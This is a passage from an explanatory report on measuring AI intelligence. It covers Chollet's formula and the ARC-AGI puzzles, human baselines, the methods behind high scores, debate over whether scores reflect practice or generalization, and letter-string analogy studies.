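With slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω(T) × θ(T) × Σ Pr(C) × GD(T, C) / (P(T) + E(T, C)) ]

The sum, Σ, runs over curricula C that bring the system up to the required skill. The terms are as follows:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ, skill threshold | The level of skill the system has to reach on the task |
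| ω, task weight | The value the tester places on the task, which also puts scores from different tasks on a common scale |
| Pr(C), curriculum probability | How likely the system is to get this particular sequence of training situations |
| GD, generalization difficulty | The share of the solution's information still missing, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that handles all the training situations perfectly |
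| P, priors | The share of the solution's information already in the system when training starts |
| E, experience | The share that reaches the system during training, leaving out anything irrelevant or already known |

Generalization difficulty is the least intuitive of these. It measures how far a simple rule that fits the training examples, like the fourth solver's shortcut in the tile puzzle, is from the rule that works everywhere. The difficulty is zero if the two rules are the same, and a system that only fits its training data will then do well. It is close to one when the training data contain almost no information about later cases.

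Systems with equal skill can differ in intelligence. Suppose three systems play a new card game equally well, and the shortest program that reaches the skill threshold is 1,000 bits long. A quick learner starts with 100 bits of that information and gets 300 from a few practice games, so it has to work out the other 600. A drilled system starts with 500 bits, because its developers built in knowledge of similar games, and gets 400 from long practice, which leaves 100 to work out. The third system, a program written by an expert, contains the whole solution from the start. For simplicity, assume that the task weight times the threshold equals 1, that each system has one curriculum, and that the sources of information don't overlap.

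| | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 |
| Drilled system | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 |
| Expert's program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 1 = 0 |

By this measure, the quick learner is more than 13 times as intelligent as the drilled system, and the expert's program has no intelligence. The result also depends on reliability. If the quick learner reached the threshold under only half of the possible curricula, weighted by probability, its result would fall to 0.75.

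Built-in knowledge can lower a system's measured intelligence in two ways, because it adds to the priors and reduces how far the system has to generalize. It is debatable whether a large language model's pretraining on much of the internet counts as priors or as experience, but the choice matters little here because both are in the denominator.

The formula does not count computing power. A system that tried billions of candidate rules until one fit three examples could get a high value, because it needed little information. Chollet acknowledged that efficiency could also refer to computation, time, energy or risk, but chose to measure only information. The omission became important when search programs of this kind won the first contest on the puzzles in 2020. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a score now describes an approach together with its computing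 budget, since any search-based method can score higher with more computing power.

### Other views of intelligence

Someone can accept the mathematics of Chollet's definition and still doubt that it captures intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. A young child may learn new things faster than an adult, while the adult can solve many more problems. Chollet's definition concerns the child's kind of advantage, whereas a definition based on breadth of ability gives more credit for the adult's.

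The best-known earlier formula comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game or problem that a computer can describe and that gives the agent rewards. The formula is Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where V is the total reward the agent π can expect in environment μ, and K is the environment's algorithmic complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

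Deep Blue does badly on both measures, for different reasons. Legg and Hutter give it a very low value because it fails in almost every environment except chess. For Chollet, the main problem is that its developers supplied the skill. An agent with good built-in strategies for thousands of environments could do well on Legg and Hutter's measure, which places no limits on how an agent works inside, but those strategies would lower its value in Chollet's formula.

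Neither formula is a practical test, because algorithmic complexity cannot be computed in general, only approximated. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes Legg and Hutter's measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the result depends on the choice of reference computer and comes almost entirely from very simple environments. Chollet's formula avoids the dominance of simple environments by letting the tester choose the tasks and their weights, but the result then depends on those choices.

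### The puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of small learning problems. Each task usually shows about three pairs of grids, in which an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker then gets a new input and has to construct the output, including its size. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colors. The answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts at each test input, and later competitions allowed two.

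The following task is invented, but it uses a rule from one of Chollet's examples. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is a black cell.

| | Example 1 input | Example 1 output | Example 2 input | Example 2 output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | . . . . . | . . . . . | . . . . . | . . . . . | . . . . . |
| Row 2 | R R . . B | . . R R B | . R R . . | . . . . . | B . . . R |
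| Row 3 | . . . . B | . . . . B | . . . . . | . R R . . | B . . . . |
| Row 4 | . . . . . | . . . . . | . B B . . | . B B . . | . . . . . |

A rule that fits both examples is that the red object moves toward the blue object until they touch. The red object keeps its shape, and the blue object stays where it is. The red object moves two cells right in the first example and one cell down in the second, so "move red two cells right" fits only the first. In the test grid, it moves three cells left, a direction and distance that neither example shows. The second row of the answer is therefore `B R . . .`, and the other rows do not change.

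The solver needs no knowledge of language or culture here, but does need to treat two adjacent red cells as a single object and to think of one object as moving toward another, although the grids show no motion. These assumptions are core knowledge priors, an idea that Chollet took from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues. The puzzles rely on four groups of priors:

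- **Objects:** they hold together, continue to exist when something covers them, and can affect one another by contact.
- **Goals:** some changes make sense as the result of an intention, such as finding a way through a maze.
- **Numbers:** people can count, compare and sort small quantities, mostly below ten.
- **Geometry and topology:** shapes can be symmetrical, rotated, enlarged, connected, or inside one another.

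These priors make the comparison between humans and machines fairer, but the test still depends on prior knowledge. Chollet reasoned that people cannot take a test without their innate assumptions, so the tester should state those assumptions and let developers give them to machines. The public training tasks do this by together showing all the priors that the other tasks require.

ARC-AGI-1 has 400 training tasks and 400 harder evaluation tasks, all public. Chollet kept the other 200 hidden, and they now form two sets of 100. The private set is for systems that run without internet access, so their developers never see the tasks. The semi-private set, in use since mid-2024, is for commercial models that run on their makers' computers. Testing these models requires sending the tasks to the companies, so the tasks could leak.

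### How well people do

LeGris, Vong and colleagues at New York University ran the largest human study of the puzzles, *H-ARC* (2024). They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to attempt the 800 public tasks. Each person normally got five random tasks and three attempts at each, and learned after each attempt whether the answer was correct. About ten people tried each evaluation task. Average success was 64.2 percent on the evaluation tasks and 76.2 percent on the easier training tasks.

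Other figures for human performance are much higher, mostly because they count something else:

| Result | People | Tasks | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64.2% | 946 online workers | 400 public evaluation tasks | Average success within three attempts |
| 76.2% | 783 online workers | 400 public training tasks | Average success within three attempts |
| 83.8% | Online workers in an earlier study | 40 of the training tasks | Average success |
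| 97% and 98% | Two testers | Private tasks | Each tester's own score |
| 98.8% | All 1,729 online workers | All 800 public tasks | Tasks that at least one person solved |

The last figure shows that people can solve nearly all the tasks, but it is a poor guide to what a typical person can do. If only 37 percent of people could solve a task, there would still be a 99 percent chance that at least one of ten people chosen at random solved it. The two testers' scores come from individuals, but two people are too few to represent the public. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) attributes scores above 97 percent to people at the higher end of the range of intelligence, and adds that the hidden tasks had no official human baseline under consistent conditions.

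The figures are also easy to mix up. Vahdati and colleagues cite the New York University study for an average of 77 percent on the public evaluation tasks, but that is close to the study's result for the training tasks. Their comparison of benchmark versions lists human performance as 100 percent. By that standard, a machine that solved 80 percent of the evaluation tasks would score well below humans, but it would far outscore the average online worker. The workers averaged 47.8 percent with one attempt and 60.2 percent with two, the number allowed for competition entries.

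The 64.2 percent figure may underestimate ability. Of the 946 people who were given evaluation tasks, 242 left incomplete data. LeGris and colleagues estimated that the average would have been 55.9 percent if the dropouts had failed all their missing tasks and 68.9 percent if they had solved them all. Participants received $10 whatever their score, with a possible bonus of only $1. About 9 percent of wrong answers were copies of a grid already on the screen, which suggests that some people had given up. LeGris and colleagues describe the average as typical of internet workers paid at that rate, and caution against reading it as a universal estimate of human ability.

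A third of participants solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none. Each participant tried about five tasks, so luck explains some of this variation, and the study cannot separate the effects of ability and effort. The study is good evidence that the puzzles are solvable without special training, but it does not show that people who do well on them are also good at learning other things.

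### From the definition to the score

An ARC-AGI-1 score is the percentage of tasks for which a test-taker produces the right grid. It leaves out the formula's denominator because nobody measures what the test-taker knew beforehand or how much it had practiced. So the quick learner and the drilled system from the toy example could get the same score. To apply the full formula, a tester would need the shortest program for every task, the probability of every curriculum, and a way to tell how much of each solution was already in the system. Nobody knows how to estimate how much of a solution was already in a model with billions of internal settings, even roughly.

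Chollet could not measure each test-taker's prior knowledge and experience, so he tried to control them through the design of the test. He restricted the puzzles to core knowledge, which was meant to put humans and machines on an equal footing, and gave only a few examples per task to limit experience within it. The evaluation tasks differ from the training tasks and some are hidden, so a developer cannot simply store the answers. If these controls worked perfectly, test-takers would differ only in how well they generalize, and the number of correct grids would be a reasonable stand-in for intelligence as he defined it.

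The controls limit what a developer knows about each puzzle, but not about the puzzles in general. Anyone can study the 800 public tasks, list the kinds of rules they use and create many more like them. A hidden task will then have a new rule, but its format and most of its ingredients will be familiar. In 2019, few developers had prepared for such tasks. By the time frontier models passed 90 percent, developers had been working on the format for years, so that score was weaker evidence of developer-aware generalization than it would have been in 2019.

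The hidden tasks have also become less secure. Chollet and colleagues report that four competitions from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks and gave participants about 10,000 scores on them. A team that changes its program and sees its score rise learns something about what the hidden tasks require. Over thousands of submissions, programs can become tuned to those 100 tasks even if no one has seen them. Results on the public and private evaluation tasks are also difficult to compare, because the public tasks seem to be easier.

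Another weakness is that every puzzle has the same format, a static grid with all the relevant information in view and one accepted answer. The solver doesn't have to explore, remember earlier events, understand speech or cope with noisy measurements. Chollet's formula averages over a range of tasks, so using ARC-AGI-1 alone amounts to giving everything except grid puzzles a weight of zero. If the test is meant to measure general learning ability, it underrepresents that construct, in Messick's terms. Raven's also has one format, and its scores still predict people's results on other tests, but showing that ARC-AGI-1 scores do the same would take separate evidence.

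ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, has accepted much of this point. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, he said that ARC-AGI-1 tests a model's ability to learn within a narrow domain, but that "it does not measure AGI because it's still in a scoped domain". ARC Prize makes a bolder claim on its website, where it calls ARC-AGI the only AI benchmark that measures progress toward general intelligence. Both statements can be true if learning small grid rules is a necessary part of general intelligence, but ARC Prize would still need to show that no other test of learning measures such progress. The organizers' reports have also become more cautious. The 2024 report called generalization on novel tasks the essence of intelligence, while *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core aspect.

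Chollet has since described ARC-AGI-1 as the most basic test of fluid intelligence he could design. On this view, failing it indicates that a system has almost no ability to adapt to new problems, while passing indicates only that it has some fluid intelligence. The test's design supports this interpretation better than the much stronger claim that a high score shows human-level general intelligence.

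Chollet listed several limits in the original paper. He did not calculate how much generalization each task required, so the score gives equal credit for small and large steps beyond the examples. Scoring each task as right or wrong also discards information, and he thought a better test might let people and machines request new examples and test their ideas. He was also unsure whether the puzzles captured innate human knowledge correctly, because psychologists are still working out what that knowledge is.

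Chollet wrote that the test's validity was not yet established. He called for large studies of how people's scores relate to their performance outside the test, and for similar studies of machines once any could solve the puzzles. Yet according to Beger and colleagues, most AI studies report accuracy on a benchmark and assume that it is a good proxy for competence.

Chollet still worried that 1,000 tasks might be too few and too similar, so that a program could solve them by a shortcut that required no intelligence. He planned to check this by holding public competitions on the hidden tasks, because he expected competitors to soon find any shortcut that existed.

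## How ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were solved

The first of those competitions ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. It drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20 percent of the private tasks. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, the best commercial models scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and up to 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, its harder successor. Developers used several methods to reach these scores. What a score measures depends on how much of the work people did before the test and how much the system did during it.

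### Program search

The 2020 winner used brute force, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The program had a library of hand-written grid operations and tried combinations of them until one turned every example input into the right output. Such a program would immediately solve the puzzle in which a red object moves until it touches a blue one if its library had an operation for moving one object into contact with another. If the library could only move objects by a fixed distance, no sequence would fit both examples. Long sequences also take more computation to find, because a library of 100 operations allows 10,000 sequences of two operations and 100 million sequences of four.

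A search program can do more than the ten-line program that returns the rarest color, because it assembles rules that nobody wrote for it. But it can only solve puzzles whose concepts its developers anticipated, so its score mostly measures how well they chose the library. Programs like this dominated the contests for three more years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that basic enumeration could reach up to 50 percent, and that a large ensemble of inexpensive contest entries could reach 81 percent on the private tasks. Much of ARC-AGI-1 therefore required little of the learning ability it was designed to measure.

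### Test-time training

A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Developers normally set the weights during training and don't change them afterwards. In test-time training, the system adjusts them again for each puzzle, using the puzzle's own examples as training data.

Three examples are very few to train on, so developers create more from them. The system hides the output of one example, trains the model to produce it from the other two, and repeats this for each example. It also rotates, mirrors and recolors the whole puzzle. Three examples in eight orientations give 24 exercises before any recoloring. After this training, the model attempts the real test input. In the red-and-blue puzzle, the rotated copies would show the object moving left and up as well as right and down, so the model would have practiced the leftward movement that the test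 input requires. The developers have in effect supplied the assumption that a rule works the same way in every orientation.

A team called the ARChitects used this method to achieve the best prize-winning score of the 2024 contest, 53.5 percent on the private tasks. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes how the system worked. The team first trained a language model to write grids as text, then trained it again on each test puzzle. The system collected every answer to which the model gave a high enough probability, then rotated or mirrored the puzzle and ranked the answers by how probable they remained.

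Researchers at MIT and Cornell reached 47.5 percent on the semi-private tasks with a related approach, according to ARC Prize (2024). The Cornell group had also compared models that write a program for the rule with models that produce the output grid directly. The two kinds of model did well on different types of puzzle, even with the same training data and network design. Two systems with similar overall scores can therefore fail on different tasks.

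Test-time training is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than program search is, because the system learns something from a handful of examples during the test. But the model has already practiced on similar puzzles, so the final score reflects both that practice and what it learns during the test.

### OpenAI's o3-preview

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It scored 75.7 percent on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with six tries at each, at an estimated $26 a task. With 1,024 tries at each and about 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5 percent at about $4,560 a task. ARC Prize was then paying people roughly $5 a task to solve them.

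OpenAI's earlier models GPT-3 and GPT-4o had scored only 0 percent in 2020 and 5 percent in 2024, respectively, although developers had enormously increased the amount of training in between. ARC Prize theorized that an ordinary language model stores many small procedures and retrieves whichever one fits the request, but cannot combine them into a new procedure when a puzzle requires one. ARC Prize thought that o3-preview could do this by searching through possible chains of reasoning for one that solved the puzzle, but called this speculation because OpenAI had not published the mechanism. If ARC Prize was right, o3-preview was searching for programs much as the 2020 winner did, but its steps were in ordinary language and came from general training instead of a hand-written library.

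OpenAI had trained the model on 75 percent of the public training tasks, or about 300 puzzles. The rules allowed this, because those tasks are meant for training. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much the training had helped.

The model did somewhat better on the 400 public evaluation tasks, scoring 82.8 percent at the lower setting and 91.5 percent at the higher one. It may have memorized published answers, but the public tasks also seem to be easier. With only 100 semi-private tasks, chance alone could also move the score at the lower setting by about four points. The roughly 9 percent of public tasks that the model failed even at the higher setting included some that people find straightforward, and ARC Prize concluded that the model was not AGI. It still called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks.

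### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has 1,000 public training tasks, 120 public evaluation tasks and 240 hidden ones, half semi-private and half private. It uses the same grid format and colors as ARC-AGI-1. According to *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026), the designers removed puzzles that brute force could solve, and most of the new puzzles combine two or more rules.

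In a harder version of the red-and-blue puzzle, for example, the red object might move until it touches the blue one, then change to a color that depends on how many of their cells touch. A solver has to make the move before it can work out the color. Other tasks use symbols whose meaning must be learned from the examples, or rules that change with context. All of these make the right program longer, so a blind search needs far more tries to find it.

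The designers also had more than 400 untrained people try the tasks, which gave ARC-AGI-2 a better human baseline than the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 had. Chollet and colleagues report that between two and ten people attempted each task and that every task was solvable without training. The ARC Prize Foundation puts the average solving time at about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1, while Case and Danger cite a median of 2.3 minutes per attempt.

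As with ARC-AGI-1, the claim that humans can solve 100 percent of ARC-AGI-2 describes the testers as a group. Vahdati and colleagues report that the average person scored 60 percent and that, on average, about 75 percent of the people who attempted a task solved it. These figures can differ because the first is an average over people and the second an average over tasks. A system that scores 60 percent is about level with the average tester, and the best models now score far higher. Because each task had ten testers or fewer, the study can show that a task is solvable but gives only a rough idea of how hard it is.

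### Synthetic puzzles in bulk

The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2 and strictly limited computing power. Each entry had to run without internet access on four modest graphics processors and had twelve hours for all 240 hidden tasks, an average of three minutes each. NVARC, a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, had the best score on the private tasks, 24.03 percent, at about 20 cents a task.

NVARC used test-time training on a small language model with 4 billion weights, but put much of its effort into practice material. A developer can ask a language model to write a short program that generates puzzles with a particular rule, then run the program on random grids to get as many examples as needed. NVARC created many puzzles and trained its model on 3.26 million samples, counting altered copies. NVARC is an extreme case of the practiced solver. Vahdati and colleagues think the need for so much material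 confirms that reasoning in these systems still depends on knowledge.

More practice material does not always help. Nguyen and Trinh built 95,993 new puzzles from 12,000 rules. They used a program to check that each rule behaved differently from all the others, that the examples ruled out the most similar rules, and that none of 12 simple shortcuts would work. NVARC's released model averaged 28.96 percent on the semi-private tasks before they gave it extra training. Training on 1,920 real task records raised the average to 31.72 percent. No version trained on the new puzzles scored higher, and one trained on the real tasks and all the new puzzles together scored 28.61 percent.

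The new puzzles looked unlike the real ones. Their grids were about twice as large, and the output had the same shape as the input in 10 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent in the public evaluation tasks. Practice may help mainly when it resembles the test, which would fit the view that the benchmarks measure skill at the task, or the model may have already learned what it could from its first 3.26 million samples. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and scores varied by about two points even between identical runs.

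### Results in December 2026

Commercial models do not have to run within the contest's limits. On ARC Prize's results page, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest ARC-AGI-2 score, at 95.8 percent. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has 94.2 percent, and Anthropic's best, Claude Fable 5.2, has 93.8 percent. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by two or three puzzles out of 120. ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the leading models, since ten entries from the three companies between June and November 2026 have the same score of 98.5 percent.

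In early 2026 Vahdati and colleagues compared 82 approaches and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, whatever the method. They interpreted this as a fundamental limit on combining rules. Within a year, the leading models no longer fit that interpretation. GPT-6.2 Astra scores less than three points lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1.

Systems that obey the contest's limits now score nearly as high as those that don't. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the organizers released on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, scored 91.25 percent on the private tasks, and four teams passed 85 percent, which had been the grand prize target since 2024. All the winning systems are open source and run offline. ARC Prize promised the grand prize to the top scorer because this was the last contest to use ARC-AGI-2, according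 to the rules in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026).

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the strong 2026 entries, a group of coding agents built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model that anyone can download. Several agents work on a puzzle separately, and each writes a program for the rule and runs it to see whether it works. Another agent then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. Fitting the model onto the contest's hardware required removing parts of it and storing the rest at lower precision. The system scored 87.22 on the contest's public leaderboard, which is separate from the private ranking that decides the prizes. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to any single component.

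Nguyen and Trinh reached a best score of 56.67 percent with the same language model, hardware and time limit. The difference of about 30 points must come from the surrounding software, the compression of the model and any extra training. They similarly raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 26.81 to 44.03 percent. They had trained it on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, but most of the gain came from better use of the twelve hours, such as giving every puzzle one long attempt before giving any puzzle a second. ARC Prize tested the unmodified model without a time limit, and it scored 42.4 percent when it reasoned at length and 22.8 percent when it reasoned briefly.

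Software built around a model can also raise its score without changing its weights. ARC Prize (2025) verified a system by the company Poetiq that repeatedly checks and revises the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The system raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31 to 54 percent and the cost from $0.81 to about $31 per task. Such scores support conclusions about the model alone only when the software and budget are held constant.

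### Small networks and a symbolic solver

Other developers have tried to solve the puzzles with very small networks. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million weights, less than a five-hundredth of NVARC's. It starts with a guess at the output grid and applies the same network up to 16 times to improve it. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 weights and no training before the test. For each puzzle, it starts a new network from random weights and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle, on the principle that a compact description captures the rule. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes per task on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

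The table compares three large language models with small networks trained only on puzzles. The small networks' scores come from their developers, and the language models' scores come from ARC Prize.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5% | 42.4% |
| Simplified version of the Tiny Recursive Model | 50.0% | 8.3% |
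| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% |
| Small transformer trained at test time | 44% | 7% |

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) presents the simplified version, and the last row is from Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. The small networks' scores fall by more than four fifths from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, while the strongest large models' scores fall little. Vakde explains that ARC is a good test for small models because each puzzle has its own rule, but the training set contains every concept that the evaluation puzzles need. A network can then do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 by learning those concepts one at a time but will struggle when a puzzle combines several, which may explain the small networks' drop.

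The tiny models' repeated revision of an answer, which resembles reasoning, may not explain their success on ARC-AGI-1. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared recursive networks with a plain network trained without the repetition. The recursive networks did far better on Sudoku and mazes, but the plain network was competitive on ARC-AGI-1. No system in the comparison scored above 12 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

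Even among small networks, the amount of training varies more than their size suggests. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) reports that one such solver trains on hundreds of thousands of generated examples before it is given a test puzzle, and then needs only a little adjustment. Others start untrained and learn from hundreds of altered copies of the test puzzle. Researchers usually report the training done before the test but give much less attention to training on the test puzzle itself, so two small networks with equal scores may have needed very different amounts of experience.

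Case and Danger went further and used no neural networks. Their solver, AlexNot, looks for short programs that explain the examples with few errors. It randomly alters a large set of candidate programs and keeps the better ones, while hand-built pattern detectors based on core knowledge guide the search. It scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the equivalent of 16 out of 120, at $0.000035 a task. Case and Danger conclude that symbolic reasoning alone can show some fluid intelligence. As with the 2020 search programs, however, some of the credit belongs to whoever chose the pattern detectors.

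They also combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. NVARC's system alone had scored between 27.64 and 29.72 percent on hidden tasks, so the combination may be better than either part. But identical NVARC runs vary by about two points, so a single result cannot establish this.

### ARC Prize's diagnosis

The ARC Prize Foundation, which organizes the tests, doubts that high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 still measure adaptation. Its *ARC-AGI-3* report describes a shortcut that can work even when the test puzzles are hidden. A developer asks a model to invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, uses a program to check the solutions, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, the model has practiced on something close to almost any task the designers might have hidden, so it has little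 or nothing left to work out during the test.

The shortcut works only if the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, as they do in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The foundation believes the leading models have used something like this shortcut, whether or not their developers intended it. It recommends that designers make hidden tasks clearly different in kind from the public ones.

Models receive ARC puzzles as rows of digits, with each digit from 0 to 9 standing for a color. In a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colors, yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches the official color code. Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green, so the model had almost certainly learned the code from ARC material and recognized the format.

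A model's knowledge of the color code is weak evidence for the diagnosis. The code is public, along with more than a thousand puzzles and a great deal of discussion about them. A model could know that 3 means green whether it had read only a few web pages about ARC or practiced on ten million imitations, and the observation fits both histories about equally well. It is even weaker evidence that the model had memorized the hidden puzzles, which would require a leak, and the foundation does not claim this. When ARC Prize first published the diagnosis in December 2025, it said it was not sure how much this kind of overfitting was helping models.

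A tester could learn more by changing the digits, so that 3 no longer means green, or by replacing them with letters, although a drop in scores might only mean that the new format was harder to read. Better still, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, and compare them on the hidden tasks. This would directly measure how much practice helps, but only the companies that train the leading models can do it at full scale.

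### The case for real generalization

One argument that the scores reflect a real ability is that the test tasks are hidden. Unless they leaked, a model cannot retrieve the answers and has to work out at least how familiar concepts combine in each task. This is at least local generalization on Chollet's scale, and the multi-step rules of ARC-AGI-2 make it more demanding than recognizing cats in new photographs.

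The history of the scores also suggests that exposure to ARC alone doesn't explain the later gains. Language models had been trained on text about ARC for years without scoring well. As of March 2026, according to the foundation, the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they had to answer without a reasoning stage, although they had presumably been trained on the same web pages as the reasoning models built on them. This suggests that something in the reasoning makes the difference, but the evidence is limited because developers give reasoning models additional training, which could include millions of imitation puzzles.

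Nguyen and Trinh's experiment gives the defender some support, since training on nearly 96,000 extra puzzles did not improve NVARC's model. If practice could replace adaptation, one might expect at least a small gain. It is also hard to describe what Frieder's agents do as pure recall, because they propose a rule, run it as a program and revise their answers. That procedure could work on puzzles quite unlike any in the training data, even if training has made the first proposals much better.

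ARC Prize concedes that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, can adapt to tasks further from their training than earlier models could, and represent real progress. Both sides accept that the models solve new puzzles of a familiar kind. They disagree about how far those puzzles are from what the models have practiced, which nobody outside the companies can measure. The scores therefore support the view that the benchmarks measure skill at the task, but do little to settle whether they also measure general intelligence.

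### Equal scores from a specialist and a general model

Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in the 2026 contest. A year earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best verified score of any commercial model without added software, 37.6 percent. The two scores are nearly equal for a test of 120 tasks.

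Claude Opus 4.5 can also write software and discuss a contract, so it makes sense to ask whether its puzzle score predicts how well it would handle other unfamiliar problems. That question hardly applies to a small network built for colored grids, but the network's score is better evidence about efficient learning. Its developers can list everything they trained it on, and it is far too small to have absorbed much of the internet, so its result supports a fairly clear conclusion about a narrow skill. Outsiders can't list what Claude Opus 4.5 was trained on, and its score might reflect quick learning or long practice, so what the score shows about its much broader ability is uncertain.

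Two general models can also score about the same on ARC-AGI-2 and very differently on a less familiar test. ARC Prize lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 83.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and Inkling 2 Small, by the company Thinking Machines, at 81.7 percent. On ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static grids with small games whose rules and goals the player must discover, Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44 percent and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55 percent. Differences in the software around the models may account for part of the gap, since the results page does not state each entry's test setup. Even so, their ARC-AGI-2 scores alone gave no reason to expect such a large difference.

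## Letter-string analogies: one set of puzzles, two explanations

A tester who suspects that a high score comes from practice can change the puzzles so that the practice no longer helps. Researchers began doing this in 2023 with puzzles made of letters, on which OpenAI's GPT-3 had outscored college students. People did about as well on the changed puzzles as on the originals, but the scores of GPT-3 and its successors fell sharply. Some researchers concluded that the models had depended on familiar material. Others thought the changes had made the puzzles harder for a reason unrelated to analogy.

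### Why the puzzles use letters

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string puzzles in the 1980s, and he and Melanie Mitchell developed a program called Copycat to solve them. If abcd becomes abce, for example, what does ijkl become? Most people answer ijkm, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Someone who reads the change as "replace the last letter with e" will answer ijke, but Mitchell (2001) argues in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* that almost everyone finds one level of abstraction the most appropriate.

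Some puzzles require the solver to adapt the rule. If abc becomes abd, then replacing the last letter of kji with its successor gives kjj, which ignores that kji runs backwards. Most people change the first letter instead and answer lji. The letters in mrrjjj are not in alphabetical order, but they form groups of one, two and three, so a satisfying answer is mrrjjjj, with groups of one, two and four. Mitchell calls these adjustments conceptual slippage and considers them the essence of finding a good analogy.

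Letters suited this purpose because a solver needs to know little about them. Copycat had the order of the alphabet built in, forwards and backwards, but not the fact that S is the 19th letter, and it did little counting beyond three. If the puzzles need no other knowledge, a good answer should reflect an ability to see abstract similarities, which is what Mitchell wanted to study.

### GPT-3 against undergraduates

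For *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu wrote a new set of letter-string problems and gave them to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. The problems used six kinds of change: extending a sequence, replacing a letter with its successor, replacing a letter with its predecessor, removing a repeated letter, correcting a wrong letter (abcwe becomes abcde), and sorting a jumbled sequence (adcbe becomes abcde). In the easiest problems, the solver applied the change to another string of the same form. Harder problems had one to three complications, such as doubled letters, reversed order, or numbers in place of letters.

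GPT-3 had no training on the task, yet its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times those of the students. If the students had solved half the problems, GPT-3 would have solved about 64 percent. Most of its advantage came from the easiest problems. Complications lowered both scores, and GPT-3 tended to struggle with the same kinds of problem as the students (a correlation of 0.70).

GPT-3 also outscored 40 students on digit matrices, a text version of Raven's that the researchers invented for the study, but the students clearly beat it at recognizing which of two stories was analogous to a third. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) later confirmed the digit-matrix effects with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B.

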